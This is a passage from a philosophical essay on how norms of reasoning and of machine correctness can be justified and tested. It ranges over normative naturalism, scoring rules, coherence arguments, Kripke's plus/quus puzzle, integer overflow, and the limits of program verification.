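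Brain scanning is a less obvious example. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, but neuroscientists use it to draw conclusions about electrical signalling between nerve cells. In 2001 a group measured both at once. Blood flow rose and fell with the signals entering an area and the processing inside it, but not with the signals the area sent out. Wrenn points out that this finding is also advice to use fMRI to find areas that are receiving or processing signals, not areas that are sending them.

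The philosopher of science Larry Laudan applied this idea to scientific method and called the result *normative naturalism*. He rewrote methodological rules as conditionals. For example, Karl Popper banned ad hoc hypotheses, which scientists add only to rescue a theory from a failed prediction. Laudan's version says that if you want very risky theories, you should avoid such hypotheses. Sankey (1996) explains in *Normative naturalism and the challenge of relativism* that such a rule is true only if using the method is in fact associated with getting the result. The evidence is usually comparative, because the rule recommends one method over the available alternatives.

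Drug trials show how a discovery can change a method. Once doctors learned that patients often improve after taking a dummy pill, they had a reason not to tell patients who was getting the real drug. They later found that a doctor's expectations could affect her assessment of a patient, so they withheld this information from the doctors assessing patients too. The advice to use double-blind trials would be pointless if expectations had no effect.

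John Worrall objected that if methods can change like this, we can call science progressive only by the standards we happen to hold now. Laudan answered that keeping a standard fixed does nothing to justify it, since a relativist could ask why anybody should use a method that scientists had followed for ever. Laudan's own justification was past performance. If one method has consistently promoted an aim and its rival has not, he wrote, we should assume that the first is more likely to promote it in future. (A sceptic can ask what justifies that assumption.)

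Doppelt (2022), in *The Naturalist Conception of Methodological Standards in Science*, objects that Laudan's account explains scientists' debates about method poorly. Regnault's work on thermometers seems to support Doppelt. Regnault rejected mercury because thermometers of the same type disagreed in the same bath, and he did not first collect evidence that physicists who insisted on such agreement had found better laws. Laudan could answer that a type of instrument that gives two readings for one temperature obviously cannot serve the aim of measuring it. That is a fair reply, but it means that the rule requiring agreement rests more on an assumption about temperature than on a record of past success.

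### Scoring systems of reasoning

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz extended this approach to logic and probability. In *Truth-conduciveness as the primary epistemic justification of normative systems of reasoning* (2011), he argued that a norm of reasoning is justified chiefly by leading to true beliefs, not by agreeing with intuition or authority. For example, logicians can prove that whenever "p" and "if p then q" are true, "q" is true as well. They can know this result of using the rule without observing it, so norms can sometimes be tested by their results without experiments.

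Schurz and Hertwig (2019), in *Cognitive Success*, proposed a common measure for all systems of reasoning:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability.

*Applicability* is the share of the intended questions for which the system yields a prediction, and *ecological validity* is the average score of those predictions. Deductive logic has perfect validity, but outside mathematics people can rarely use it to learn anything new, because few generalisations have no exceptions.

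Schurz and Paul Thorn compared four systems for reasoning with rough generalisations such as "birds can fly" and "birds have wings". Someone using the most cautious system, O, may conclude little more than she was told. With P, she may add that birds with wings can fly. With Z, she may also conclude that male birds can fly, because she assumes that being male makes no difference until she learns otherwise. The same assumption would have led her to think that Pip could fly before she heard about penguins. With QC, she treats the generalisations as having no exceptions, so she infers that whatever cannot fly is not a bird.

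Schurz and Thorn simulated small worlds with four yes-or-no properties and random probabilities. They gave each system four generalisations that held at least 70% of the time, and checked its predictions for up to 460 others. They scored each system by how much better its predictions were than guesses.

| System | Applicability | Ecological validity | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.009 |
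| P | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.011 |
| Z | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| QC | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.018 |

Z came first, and it stayed first under three other ways of scoring. Nobody could have reached this result by consulting intuitions about birds. But it depends on counting an unanswered question as zero. A user who considered mistakes much worse than unanswered questions might reasonably prefer O.

### When a simple rule predicts better

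The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the most sustained use of this approach in the study of human judgement. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) recounts that during the Cold War economists and other social scientists built their work on consistency axioms, expected utility maximisation and Bayesian updating. In the 1970s psychologists began to treat these as a universal norm for individual decisions. Gigerenzer's alternative is *ecological rationality*, the fit between a way of reasoning and the environment in which someone uses it. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) describes how to study this fit by identifying the goal, the available strategies and the structure of the environment, then finding out under what conditions one strategy reaches the goal better than another.

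In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared a simple rule with multiple regression, a standard statistical method. They used 20 sets of real data, on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They reduced the clues in each set to yes or no, and the task was always to use them to say which of two items ranked higher, for example which of two schools had more drop-outs. Regression gives every clue a weight and adds up the weighted clues. The simple rule, *take-the-best*, ranks the clues by how often each one points to the right answer and uses only the first one on which the two items differ.

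The researchers fitted both methods to a random half of the items in each set and tested them on the other half. Regression was right 77% of the time on the first half, and take-the-best 75%. Regression fell to 68% on the second half, while take-the-best fell only to 71%, although take-the-best used an average of 2.4 clues and regression used 7.7. Regression had fitted its many weights to chance patterns in the first half that did not recur in the second, which statisticians call overfitting.

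Sometimes the extra clues cannot change the answer. Suppose three clues have the weights 4, 2 and 1. An item with only the first clue scores 4 and an item with only the other two scores 3, so the other two can never outweigh the first. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which this condition, or one of two similar ones, held in at least 90% of comparisons.

Speed can be another advantage. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) describe a procedure for classifying heart-attack patients as high or low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. A doctor who uses it can start treatment without waiting for all the usual measurements.

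These results do not show that simple rules are better in general. Czerlinski's group reduced the clues to yes or no, which discarded detail that regression might have used. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love found that methods which gave the weaker clues less weight predicted better than methods which ignored those clues or used them at full weight. The comparison can also depend on the amount of data. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues simulated strategies that chose between lotteries after sampling them, with 6,000 problems in each of 20 environments. One simple rule ignored how likely the prizes were and averaged the different amounts on offer. On a scale where 100 meant always choosing the better lottery, this rule scored 93.1 after five draws from each lottery, and calculating expected values from the same draws scored 94.0. After 50 draws the scores were 93.7 and 99.3.

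### Where the bridge premise comes from

Evidence bears on a norm only through a bridge premise, such as that right rules of navigation bring more ships home. Suppose 95% of ships arrive safely if their navigators use the right rules, and 80% if they use the wrong ones. If we start at even odds, one safe arrival raises the probability that a navigator's rules are right from 0.50 to 0.54. Ten arrivals in a row multiply the odds by (0.95/0.80)¹⁰, or about 5.6, which raises the probability to 0.85. If the first voyage ends in a wreck, the probability drops to 0.20. (This assumes that one voyage's luck does not affect the next.)

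Quine and Laudan do not have to add this premise. For them, saying that a rule of navigation is right means that it brings more ships home. So a claim about which rule is right is an ordinary factual claim, with a probability that evidence can change. They can still agree with Husserl that a law of arithmetic is not a law about wheels, because they test whether using the law gets people what they want.

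A drawback of this view is that "right" now means "right for getting to port", so a smuggler who wants to avoid the port needs different rules. Knowing when ships arrive also doesn't tell us how to compare a navigator who is always a day late with one who is usually early but loses a ship every ten years.

### One record and two rankings

The problem of measurement arises even when everyone has the same aim. For example, two forecasters might each give a probability for two events, and both events happen.

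| | Forecasts | Mean squared error | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 0.99 and 0.30 | 0.245 | 0.607 |
| Second forecaster | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring forecasts by their mean squared error in 1950. This is the average squared distance of the forecast probability from 1 for events that happen and from 0 for those that don't, so the first forecaster scores (0.01² + 0.70²)/2. The logarithmic loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better on both. The second forecaster does better by squared error and the first by logarithmic loss.

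We might hope to dismiss one of the measures as defective. The obvious defect would be that it rewards forecasters for saying something other than what they believe. Absolute error has this fault. Someone who thinks rain is 60% likely expects an error of 0.48 if she says so, and only 0.40 if she claims to be certain. But suppose she believes p, reports q, and faces squared error. Her expected loss is

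p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

whose slope with respect to q is 2(q − p). It is lowest at q = p, so honesty is her best policy. Under logarithmic loss the slope is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)), which is also zero only at q = p. Statisticians call such measures *proper*, and since both are proper, this test cannot separate them.

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that which of two such forecasters is better can depend on who uses the forecasts. Imagine a farmer who can protect her crop from frost by paying a fraction c of its value, and who does so whenever the forecast probability of frost exceeds c. Suppose the two events were frosts. If protection costs 0.4 of a crop, she protects one crop and loses the other by following the first forecaster, at a total cost of 1.4 crops. By following the second, she protects both for 0.8. If protection costs 0.7, following the first costs her 1.7 crops, while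 following the second costs her 2 because she protects neither.

A proper measure adds up the avoidable losses of many such farmers. When a frost comes, a farmer who did nothing loses 1 − c more than she needed to, and the farmers who did nothing are those for whom c is above the forecast q. If every value of c gets the same weight, 2, the total from c = q to c = 1 is

∫ 2(1 − c) dc = (1 − q)²,

which is the squared error. If the weight is instead 1/(c(1 − c)), which is very large when protection is nearly free or costs nearly as much as the crop, the total is

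∫ (1/c) dc = −ln q,

the logarithmic loss. So choosing between the measures amounts to deciding whose losses matter most, and the forecasters' record does not contain that information.

A longer record would help if one forecaster knew the true probabilities, because that forecaster would, on average, beat everybody else under both measures. But real forecasters are usually imperfect in different ways, so their ranking can still depend on the measure. Schurz and Hertwig admit that intuition can play a part in choosing the details of a score, and they expect robust results to hold when the score is changed. The ranking of their four systems did hold, but the ranking of these forecasters doesn't, so it may be sensible to say only for whom each one is better.

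### Probability rules without a track record

Some arguments for the laws of probability are based on results but need no record of them. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti gave the first, the *Dutch book* argument, in the 1920s and 1930s. Suppose Carol is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 60% confident that it won't. She regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If her confidence in the two outcomes had added up to less than 100%, he could have guaranteed himself a profit by buying the tickets from her. People whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability are *coherent*, and no bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from them in this way.

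Coherence protects a bettor from a certain loss but not from a likely one. Schurz and Hertwig imagine a woman who would take either side of an even-odds bet that a fair die will land on six. She is coherent, but she loses an average of 67 cents for every dollar she stakes on a six. The Dutch book argument gives her no reason to change her mind, even after she has lost everything.

The *accuracy dominance* argument, which James Joyce developed in 1998 from a theorem of de Finetti's, doesn't need a bookmaker. Suppose Carol assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Whether or not it rains, her squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36, which add up to 0.52. If she had assigned 0.5 to each, the total would have been 0.50 either way. She can therefore know today, without checking any past forecasts, that a particular coherent set of beliefs is more accurate than hers. De Finetti proved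 that for every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set has a smaller total squared error whatever happens.

This result holds under both proper measures, unlike the ranking of the forecasters. By logarithmic loss, Carol's total is 1.43 and the alternative's is 1.39. But the result does depend on using a proper measure. If exactly one of three outcomes will happen, someone who gives each a probability of one third has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who incoherently gives each a probability of zero has a total of only 1. A defender can reply that absolute error is a bad measure, but the usual reason for calling it bad is that it discourages honest reports by people who believe p and 1 − p, and those people are already coherent.

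The argument also shows only that some coherent beliefs are better than Carol's, not that all of them are. Arkes and colleagues give the example of a person who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives 1% to the claim that it does. These beliefs are coherent but badly wrong. They compare this person with another who gives 99.9% to the claim that HIV causes AIDS and 1% to its denial, which is slightly incoherent but nearly right. Researchers have estimated that about 330,000 people died because the South African government delayed providing treatment while it held a view like the first person's.

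### What does incoherence cost?

If standards are tested by their results, it matters how often incoherence harms people. Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence of such harm, beginning with the *money pump*. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay a penny for each swap and end up with what she started with, three pennies poorer. In 107 articles, they found no case of anyone being continually exploited this way.

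They then looked at *preference reversals*. Many people would rather have a ticket with a high chance of a small prize than one with a low chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second. If Carol values the first at $3 and the second at $5, a trader can sell her the second for $5, swap it for the first, which she prefers, and buy that back for $3. She has lost $2 and has no ticket. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether they cost people anything. In those four experiments, after traders exploited people's reversals, people either made fewer of them or lost less by them. In one, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds.

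When the researchers asked roughly 1,000 specialists for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate, they received ten studies and thought only one worth further scrutiny. They also cite a survey of 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of the respondents' estimates with Bayes' theorem did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

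Arkes and colleagues note that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none. Researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test, or failed to publish studies that found nothing. The four experiments can also be read as evidence of harm. If people abandon incoherent preferences once somebody exploits them, those preferences were harmful, and money pumps may be rare only because people correct themselves in time. Ramsey's defenders add that the bookmaker was meant to show that Carol treats two prices as fair when together they guarantee a loss, not to predict what will happen to her. That explains what is wrong with her beliefs, but it doesn't show that making them coherent is worth the trouble. For someone who judges norms by results, learning more about the weather may often be a better use of Carol's time.

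### Can anyone test an aim?

Wrenn compares two pieces of advice: people who want to get the most out of their dinner should eat with friends, and people who want to get the most out of their heroin should take it with friends. Both might be true, but the second gives nobody a good reason to act, because the aim is not worth having. He concludes that engineering can supply norms about means but cannot show that truth or prediction is worth pursuing. Quine said that his engineering raised no question of ultimate value, but he gave little reason to think that the theory of knowledge could avoid that question. In *Naturalism and Rationality*, Hookway likewise separates the claim that facts help us choose our means, which nobody seriously doubts, from the much stronger claim that every normative question about knowledge is about how to choose means.

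One reply is that nearly everybody shares the aim of predicting well. Schurz and Hertwig argue that cooks, clerks and pilots all have to predict what will happen if they act in a certain way, so success at prediction helps with almost any purpose. They admit that an "ought" still does not follow, so they add the premise that it is by and large good to help people attain their personal goals. They call this a moral intuition, not a cognitive one. The qualification "by and large" is needed because a true belief can sometimes lead to harm. Stephen Stich described a man whose true belief about when his flight left got him on board a plane that crashed. A false belief would have saved him, but nobody could recommend having false beliefs about flight times as a general policy.

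The other reply is that evidence can count against an aim by showing that nobody can achieve it. Sankey explains that, for Laudan, facts and methods constrain aims as well as being constrained by them. Many early scientists wanted to prove exact laws of nature with certainty from observation. They could not, because measurements never single out one exact formula, as Husserl argued about gravity. Their successors settled for laws that were well supported. Laudan also found cases where scientists' practice no longer matched their official aim. Some eighteenth-century scientists professed to avoid unobservable entities while their best theories posited invisible fluids, and their successors eventually changed the stated aim.

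Someone may still value an unattainable ideal because she can get closer to it, as thermometer makers do with Thomson's perfect engine. Then her real aim is to get closer, which she can achieve. Showing that an aim is impossible also doesn't help us choose between the possible ones. The appeal to shared aims is more useful here, since rivals can use it to settle many disputes about method without agreeing on what is ultimately valuable. But an aim that everybody shares may be too vague to decide between the rivals. Two farmers can both want accurate frost forecasts but have good reason to hire different forecasters, because protection costs one of them 0.4 of a crop and the other 0.7.

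## What settles which norm a device answers to

The two farmers could disagree about which forecaster to hire because both took a forecast to be a probability of frost, so they knew which events to check it against. Someone who finds an unfamiliar machine in a cellar doesn't know what to check its answers against. If she presses 2 and 3 and the machine shows 5, she may guess that it adds, but she can't call any later answer a mistake until she knows what the machine is supposed to show. The earlier calculation about evidence for a norm doesn't address this difficulty, because it assumes that testers know which norm to test for.

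### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the best-known argument that behaviour cannot tell us this, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, sets out the example of a person who has so far added only numbers below 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "+" she has always meant *quus*, which works like this:

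x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If so, she should have answered 5 to be consistent with what she meant before. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but he wants to know which fact about her shows that she meant plus.

Her past answers don't show it, because plus and quus agree on all of them. (If she has added larger numbers, the sceptic can replace 57 with a number she has not reached.) She never told herself that 68 + 57 should come to 125. She may say that she meant to apply the same function as before, but Kripke replies, in a line Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, "who is to say what function this was?" If she says that she learned to add by putting two heaps together and counting them, the sceptic will suggest that by "count" she meant an operation that gives 5 whenever one of the heaps has 57 or more things in it.

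In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom used a similar argument against the idea that a norm is simply a regularity in what people or devices do. Any run of behaviour fits many regularities, and whatever happens next will continue some of them and break others. Suppose a device takes two digits and shows a number from 0 to 18. After we have tested 90 of the 100 possible pairs, 19¹⁰ functions (about six trillion) still fit the record, because each of the ten remaining pairs could have any of 19 answers. If the norm is whatever the device regularly does, its next answer cannot be a mistake, because it will fit some regularity.

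A typical mechanical "perpetual calendar" watch has this ambiguity. It adds a 29th day to February every fourth year, whereas the Gregorian calendar skips the leap day in 2100, 2200 and 2300. The two rules agree on every date from March 1900 to the end of February 2100, but the next day the watch will show 29 February when the Gregorian date is 1 March. The watch will be wrong if it is judged by the Gregorian calendar, but many makers say in advance that the owner will have to correct it by hand that day, and their watches will be working as promised.

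### What counts as a breakdown

Kripke disputed the idea that a machine is an easier case than a person because we can open it. If nothing inside a calculator responds specially to the number 57, we can predict that it will show 125 for 68 + 57, even if nobody has ever entered that sum. Kripke gave his reply in a long footnote and then in a 1984 lecture in Austria. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains the lecture from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, one version of which holds that mental states are like the states of a computer program. He thought functionalists had taken for granted that a physical machine runs one program rather than another.

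Every real machine has a finite memory. Such a machine can add numbers of any length if someone feeds in the digits in pairs from the right, because it only has to remember whether to carry a one. It can't multiply this way. To square 1 followed by n zeros, for example, it must write 1 followed by 2n zeros. When the last pair of digits arrives, it has written n zeros and must remember to write exactly n more. A machine with k internal states fails once n is larger than k. No real machine gives the right product for all numbers, so "this machine multiplies" can't mean that it does.

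Real machines also wear out, so even one built to multiply will sometimes give a wrong answer and eventually give none. Burgess imagines *nultiplication*, which gives the product of two numbers if they are smaller than N and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever enter numbers that large, so every answer the machine gives that fits multiplication also fits nultiplication.

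Saying that the machine would give the product if it didn't break down assumes the norm we were trying to find, because a machine has broken down only if it isn't doing what it is supposed to do. Suppose a cracked joint makes a calculator show 5 for 68 + 57. The calculator needs repair if it is a plus machine, but if it is a quus machine, it works perfectly and mending the joint would break it. A physicist would describe the crack in the same way in both cases. Burgess concludes that "x is malfunctioning" does not express a physical property. At best, "x is malfunctioning if considered as an implementation of program y" expresses one, once we have also said how to match the machine's physical states to the steps of the program.

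According to *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, philosophers can escape this circularity without giving up their usual definition of physical computation. They could try to describe normal conditions in purely physical terms, such as a temperature below 70 °C, a 5-volt supply and no cracked joints, and say that the calculator computes whatever it would show in those conditions. This description does not mention addition, so it isn't circular. But we chose those conditions because calculators add properly in them. Someone who wanted a quus machine would choose conditions that included the crack.

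Another answer, from followers of the philosopher David Lewis, is that some distinctions are more natural than others, whatever anyone thinks about them. A few imperfect sums might be enough to pick out addition, because addition is a natural function and quus is not, just as an imprecise hammer tap can be enough to split a crystal along one of its natural planes. Burgess says he can respond to this only with an incredulous stare. Even if Lewis's followers are right about what people mean, naturalness doesn't settle the norm for a watch. A leap year every fourth year is a simpler rule than the Gregorian one, but watchmakers can still build and sell watches that are meant to keep the Gregorian calendar.

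### One sum and four norms

Many computers contain a circuit that adds two numbers, each 32 bits (binary digits) long. Given 2,147,483,647 and 1, it returns −2,147,483,648. In binary, the first number is a 0 followed by thirty-one 1s. Adding 1 causes a carry at every 1, as it does at every 9 in 999 + 1, and leaves a 1 followed by thirty-one 0s. In the usual code for positive and negative numbers, the leftmost bit counts as −2³¹, so this pattern stands for −2,147,483,648.

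Whether the circuit has made a mistake depends on the norm.

| Norm | Correct answer | Circuit's output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary addition | 2,147,483,648 | Wrong |
| Wrap-around addition | −2,147,483,648 | Right |
| Saturating addition | 2,147,483,647 | Wrong |
| Ordinary addition, all patterns read as zero or positive | 2,147,483,648 | Right |

As an adder of positive and negative whole numbers, the circuit is wrong for about a quarter of all possible pairs. It is always right for wrap-around arithmetic, in which the smallest number follows the largest, as 1 follows 12 on a clock face. Saturating arithmetic stops at the largest number instead. Engineers use it for sound, so that a signal that is too loud stays at the maximum rather than jumping to the opposite extreme. The last row uses a different code, in which the leftmost bit counts as +2³¹. The output voltages are the same as before,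 but they now stand for the ordinary sum.

The sceptic's argument about quus relied on sums that nobody had tried. With this circuit, even a tester who had tried every input and had the wiring diagram would not know whether it was faulty. The circuit accepts 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years.

A condition that Turner gives for a physical machine to implement an abstract one shows what she is missing. Let o be what the circuit does to two patterns of voltages, a and b. Let G be the code that turns patterns into numbers, and p the operation that the norm requires. The circuit is correct if, for all a and b,

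G(o(a, b)) = p(G(a), G(b)).

Testing the circuit tells her what o is, but she also needs to know G and p.

In practice, programmers look up G and p in a specification. The rules of the programming language Java require wrap-around for these sums. The rules of C leave open what happens when a sum of positive and negative numbers goes out of range, so a program that then returns something else doesn't violate them. The same chip can run programs in both languages.

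Philosophers of computation disagree about whether a computer can make a distinctively computational mistake. Tucker (2018) argues that a theory of computation is deficient if it cannot explain how *miscomputation* is possible, and distinguishes miscomputation from failures such as a battery failing. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that there are only hardware problems and programming errors. But calling something a programming error also requires a norm, so the adder raises the same question whoever is right.

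### Designers and users

The most obvious source of a norm is the designer's intention. Burgess thinks we usually overlook the difficulty about malfunction because people build computers to run particular programs. The designer's intention also explains how a clock that never worked can be a bad clock rather than a good object of some other kind.

A complicated device has many designers, who may intend different things. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk for a congress of physicians against nuclear war, imagines a chain of them. The people want peace, the President thinks peace requires a strong defence, and the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons. Several steps later, an engineer asks a technician for a program that responds to the difference between two volts and four volts on a wire. Smith asks whose intention counts, since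 the program may do exactly what the technician intended and fail everyone else.

Kripke's sceptic can also ask what made the designer's intention to build an adder an intention about plus rather than quus. If we can't answer that question about a person who does sums, it doesn't help to ask it about a person who builds adding machines. Rapaport (2019), in *Syntax, Semantics, and Computer Programs*, also denies Turner's claim that programs must have purposes. If Rapaport is right, we cannot assume that every program comes with an intention by which to judge it.

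Perhaps the norm depends on the users instead, and a mistake can become the norm if enough people rely on it. The spreadsheet program Lotus 1-2-3 wrongly treated 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft deliberately copied the mistake in Excel so that the dates in existing spreadsheets would still match. If an engineer corrected it now, many dates would shift by a day, and users would complain that she had introduced a bug.

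Kripke offered a solution of this kind to his own puzzle, on Wittgenstein's behalf, in which we say that someone means plus by "+" when her answers agree closely enough with her community's. But if the users' practice settles the norm, it is hard to see how all the users could be wrong. If a shop's till added a cent to every bill and nobody ever noticed, we would say that the staff and customers were all mistaken, not that they had a different arithmetic. The community has also done only finitely many sums, so a version of quus with a high enough threshold fits everybody's answers.

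### Selection and misrepresentation

The philosopher Ruth Millikan proposed in 1984 that a thing's function depends on its history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. A heart therefore malfunctions if it can't pump, but not if it pumps well without making a noise. On this account, hearts have functions even if nobody designed them. The account also applies to artefacts that manufacturers keep copying because they work.

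Burgess doubts that natural selection can provide purposes. In his view, a Darwinian can say that moving blood is what the heart does, but not that it is what the heart is *for*. Millikan can reply that by "for" she means only that the heart has a certain history of natural selection. That history is enough to distinguish a malfunctioning heart from a working one, though it gives people no reason to care about the difference unless they want the animal to live.

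Fred Dretske's "Misrepresentation" (1986) uses functions to explain how an instrument can be wrong about the world. If a pointer's position depends reliably on the air pressure, it indicates the pressure whether or not anyone reads the pointer. This kind of indication can't be false, so explaining an error requires saying what the instrument has the function of indicating.

A traditional altimeter is a barometer with a scale marked in units of height. Near sea level, pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every 8 metres of height. If a pilot flies into an area where the pressure is 20 hectopascals lower than the value she set, her altimeter will read about 160 metres too high. It gives the wrong height, but a barometer with the same parts would be measuring the pressure correctly.

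The makers and users of an altimeter give it its function, so Dretske looked for natural functions in living things. Some marine bacteria that avoid oxygen contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets make them swim towards magnetic north, which takes them downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface. If someone moves them to the southern hemisphere, they swim upwards and die. We could say that the magnets misrepresent the direction of oxygen-poor water, or that they correctly indicate the magnetic field, which is no longer a good guide to oxygen. Dretske saw that the history of selection fits both descriptions, because the two directions coincided where the bacteria evolved. The history of selection can't settle which of two norms applies if they always agreed when it mattered for survival, just as past sums can't settle whether someone was using plus or quus.

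A history of selection also can't give the first altimeter a function, because there were no earlier altimeters. Millikan derived a new device's function from its maker's intentions, which she thought had functions of their own, so her account of prototypes depends on intentions too.

### Written specifications

For software, the norm usually comes from a written specification. The specification is public, and the people in Smith's chain can argue over its wording before anyone builds anything. Once they have adopted it, they treat any mismatch as a fault in the machine, as Turner's engineer does.

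Software also makes it harder to blame a worn-out part. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) distinguish negative malfunction, in which something doesn't do what it is supposed to do, from positive malfunction, in which it also has unwanted effects. They argue that a program, considered apart from any particular copy, cannot malfunction in the negative way. If we judge a program by its own text, it always does what the text requires, so we can find fault with it only by comparing it with something else, usually a specification.

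But a document sets the norm for a machine only if somebody adopts it, and its text needs interpretation. Turner (2013), in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, observes that the strings of a programming language don't determine when a program is correct until we give them a meaning. The same is true of a specification that contains the sign "+". If someone adds a sentence to explain which operation the sign stands for, Kripke's sceptic can ask what that sentence means too.

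Smith shows how easily a specification can fail to capture what its writer wanted. A programmer wants to factor numbers, so she specifies that, given C, the program must produce A and B such that A × B = C. She writes a program and proves that it meets this specification. Then she enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. She adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 still satisfies the specification. If she allows only whole numbers greater than 1, no program can satisfy the specification for 13.

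Smith says that when a proof of this kind fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program, and that people nearly always have to change both before the two match. Turner's rule that the program is at fault is compatible with this, because it applies once people have adopted the specification, whereas Smith is describing people who are still drafting it. Somebody still has to decide when the drafting is over, and until then a mismatch does not show whether the specification or the program is wrong.

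### What a proof leaves out

A proof that a program meets its specification compares two descriptions, so Smith thought computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Both descriptions depend on a model of the world, and the proof does not test that model. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up reflections from the rising Moon. The people who met to assess the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

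Smith argues that a proof would not have prevented the false alarm, because the designers had not thought of the Moon and so would have left it out of the specification too. A simulation based on the same model would not have helped either. Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist quoted by the blogger egdaylight, went further and wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements".

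The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in 1988. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure, but not about a program running on a computer, because that is a physical process. No proof can guarantee that the chip won't overheat. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, completely guarantee a program's performance. A letter in reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, protested that verification had never aimed for an absolute guarantee. Fetzer said in an online exchange that he had consistently accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

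Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, answers that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about models, and Newton's model was accurate enough to land people on the Moon. A developer of seL4, the fully verified core of an operating system, told Paulson that his team still tests code that the proof assumes to be correct, the speed of the system, and whether programs can use it as its designers intended. The last test is partly validation, since the specification itself may be wrong.

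Paulson thinks the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code. But this depends on the proof using the same arithmetic as the machine. In the 1980s Jon Bentley published a proof that a method for searching sorted lists was correct. The method repeatedly finds the middle of a range by adding the first and last positions and halving the result. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported that the version in Java's standard library, which he had written himself, failed on lists of more than about a billion items when the sum of the two positions passed 2,147,483,647 and became negative. The adder had worked exactly as Java's rules require, but Bentley's proof had assumed ordinary addition.

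Fetzer is right that a proof about a program is not a proof about a physical machine. In practice this problem is often less serious than Smith's, because chips are usually very reliable and engineers can test them further. But even with perfectly reliable chips, the Thule station would have reported the Moon as missiles every time.

### Conforming and following

A machine can conform to a norm without *following* it. The calculating machine in Husserl's example gives correct sums, but its wheels move only according to the laws of mechanics. A person who follows a rule lets it guide what she does and tries to correct herself when she notices she has broken it.

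It is hard to say what this guidance consists of. If she always had to interpret a rule before following it, she would need another rule for interpreting the first, and so on without end. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation and that shows in how we apply it. Brandom accepted this but thought that regular behavior alone was not enough. On his view, people have norms before they can state any rules, because they treat some actions as correct and others as incorrect, for instance by correcting each other.

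Testers don't need to settle whether a device understands its task. Rapaport holds that neither human computers nor computing machines need to understand what they are doing. A clerk can produce a correct table of logarithms by following simple instructions about addition, without knowing what a logarithm is. To test the table, we need to know that it is supposed to contain logarithms, whether or not the clerk knew.

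Behaviour can still be good evidence about which norm a device answers to. Suppose an engineer finds an unlabelled adder and thinks its makers were equally likely to have wanted wrap-around or saturating arithmetic. She believes that 99% of makers who want wrap-around get it, and that 2% of those who want saturation produce wrap-around by mistake. She adds 1 to the largest number and gets the smallest. The probability that the makers wanted wrap-around rises from 0.50 to 0.495 / 0.505, or about 0.98. This result depends on the 99% and the 2%, which she got from knowing something about makers of adders.

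If she now says the adder conforms to wrap-around arithmetic, this sum can't count as a test it passed. She chose the norm because the sum fitted it, and if the adder had stopped at the largest number, she would have chosen saturation and passed it by that norm instead. One in fifty makers who wanted saturation would have sold her a faulty adder, and she would have called it sound. To catch that fault, she needs to learn about the norm from something other than the outputs, such as a manual, the original order or a customer's complaint.

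## Whether a standard can be checked without relying on it

The engineer who chose her norm to fit the adder's outputs could not have detected a mistake by the adder. A driver who checks her fuel gauge only by reading it has the same problem. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described such a driver, Roxanne, in 2000. Her gauge is reliable, but she has no evidence that it is. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She combines these two beliefs to conclude that the gauge was right. After doing this every day for weeks, whatever the gauge reads, she infers from its perfect record that it is reliable.

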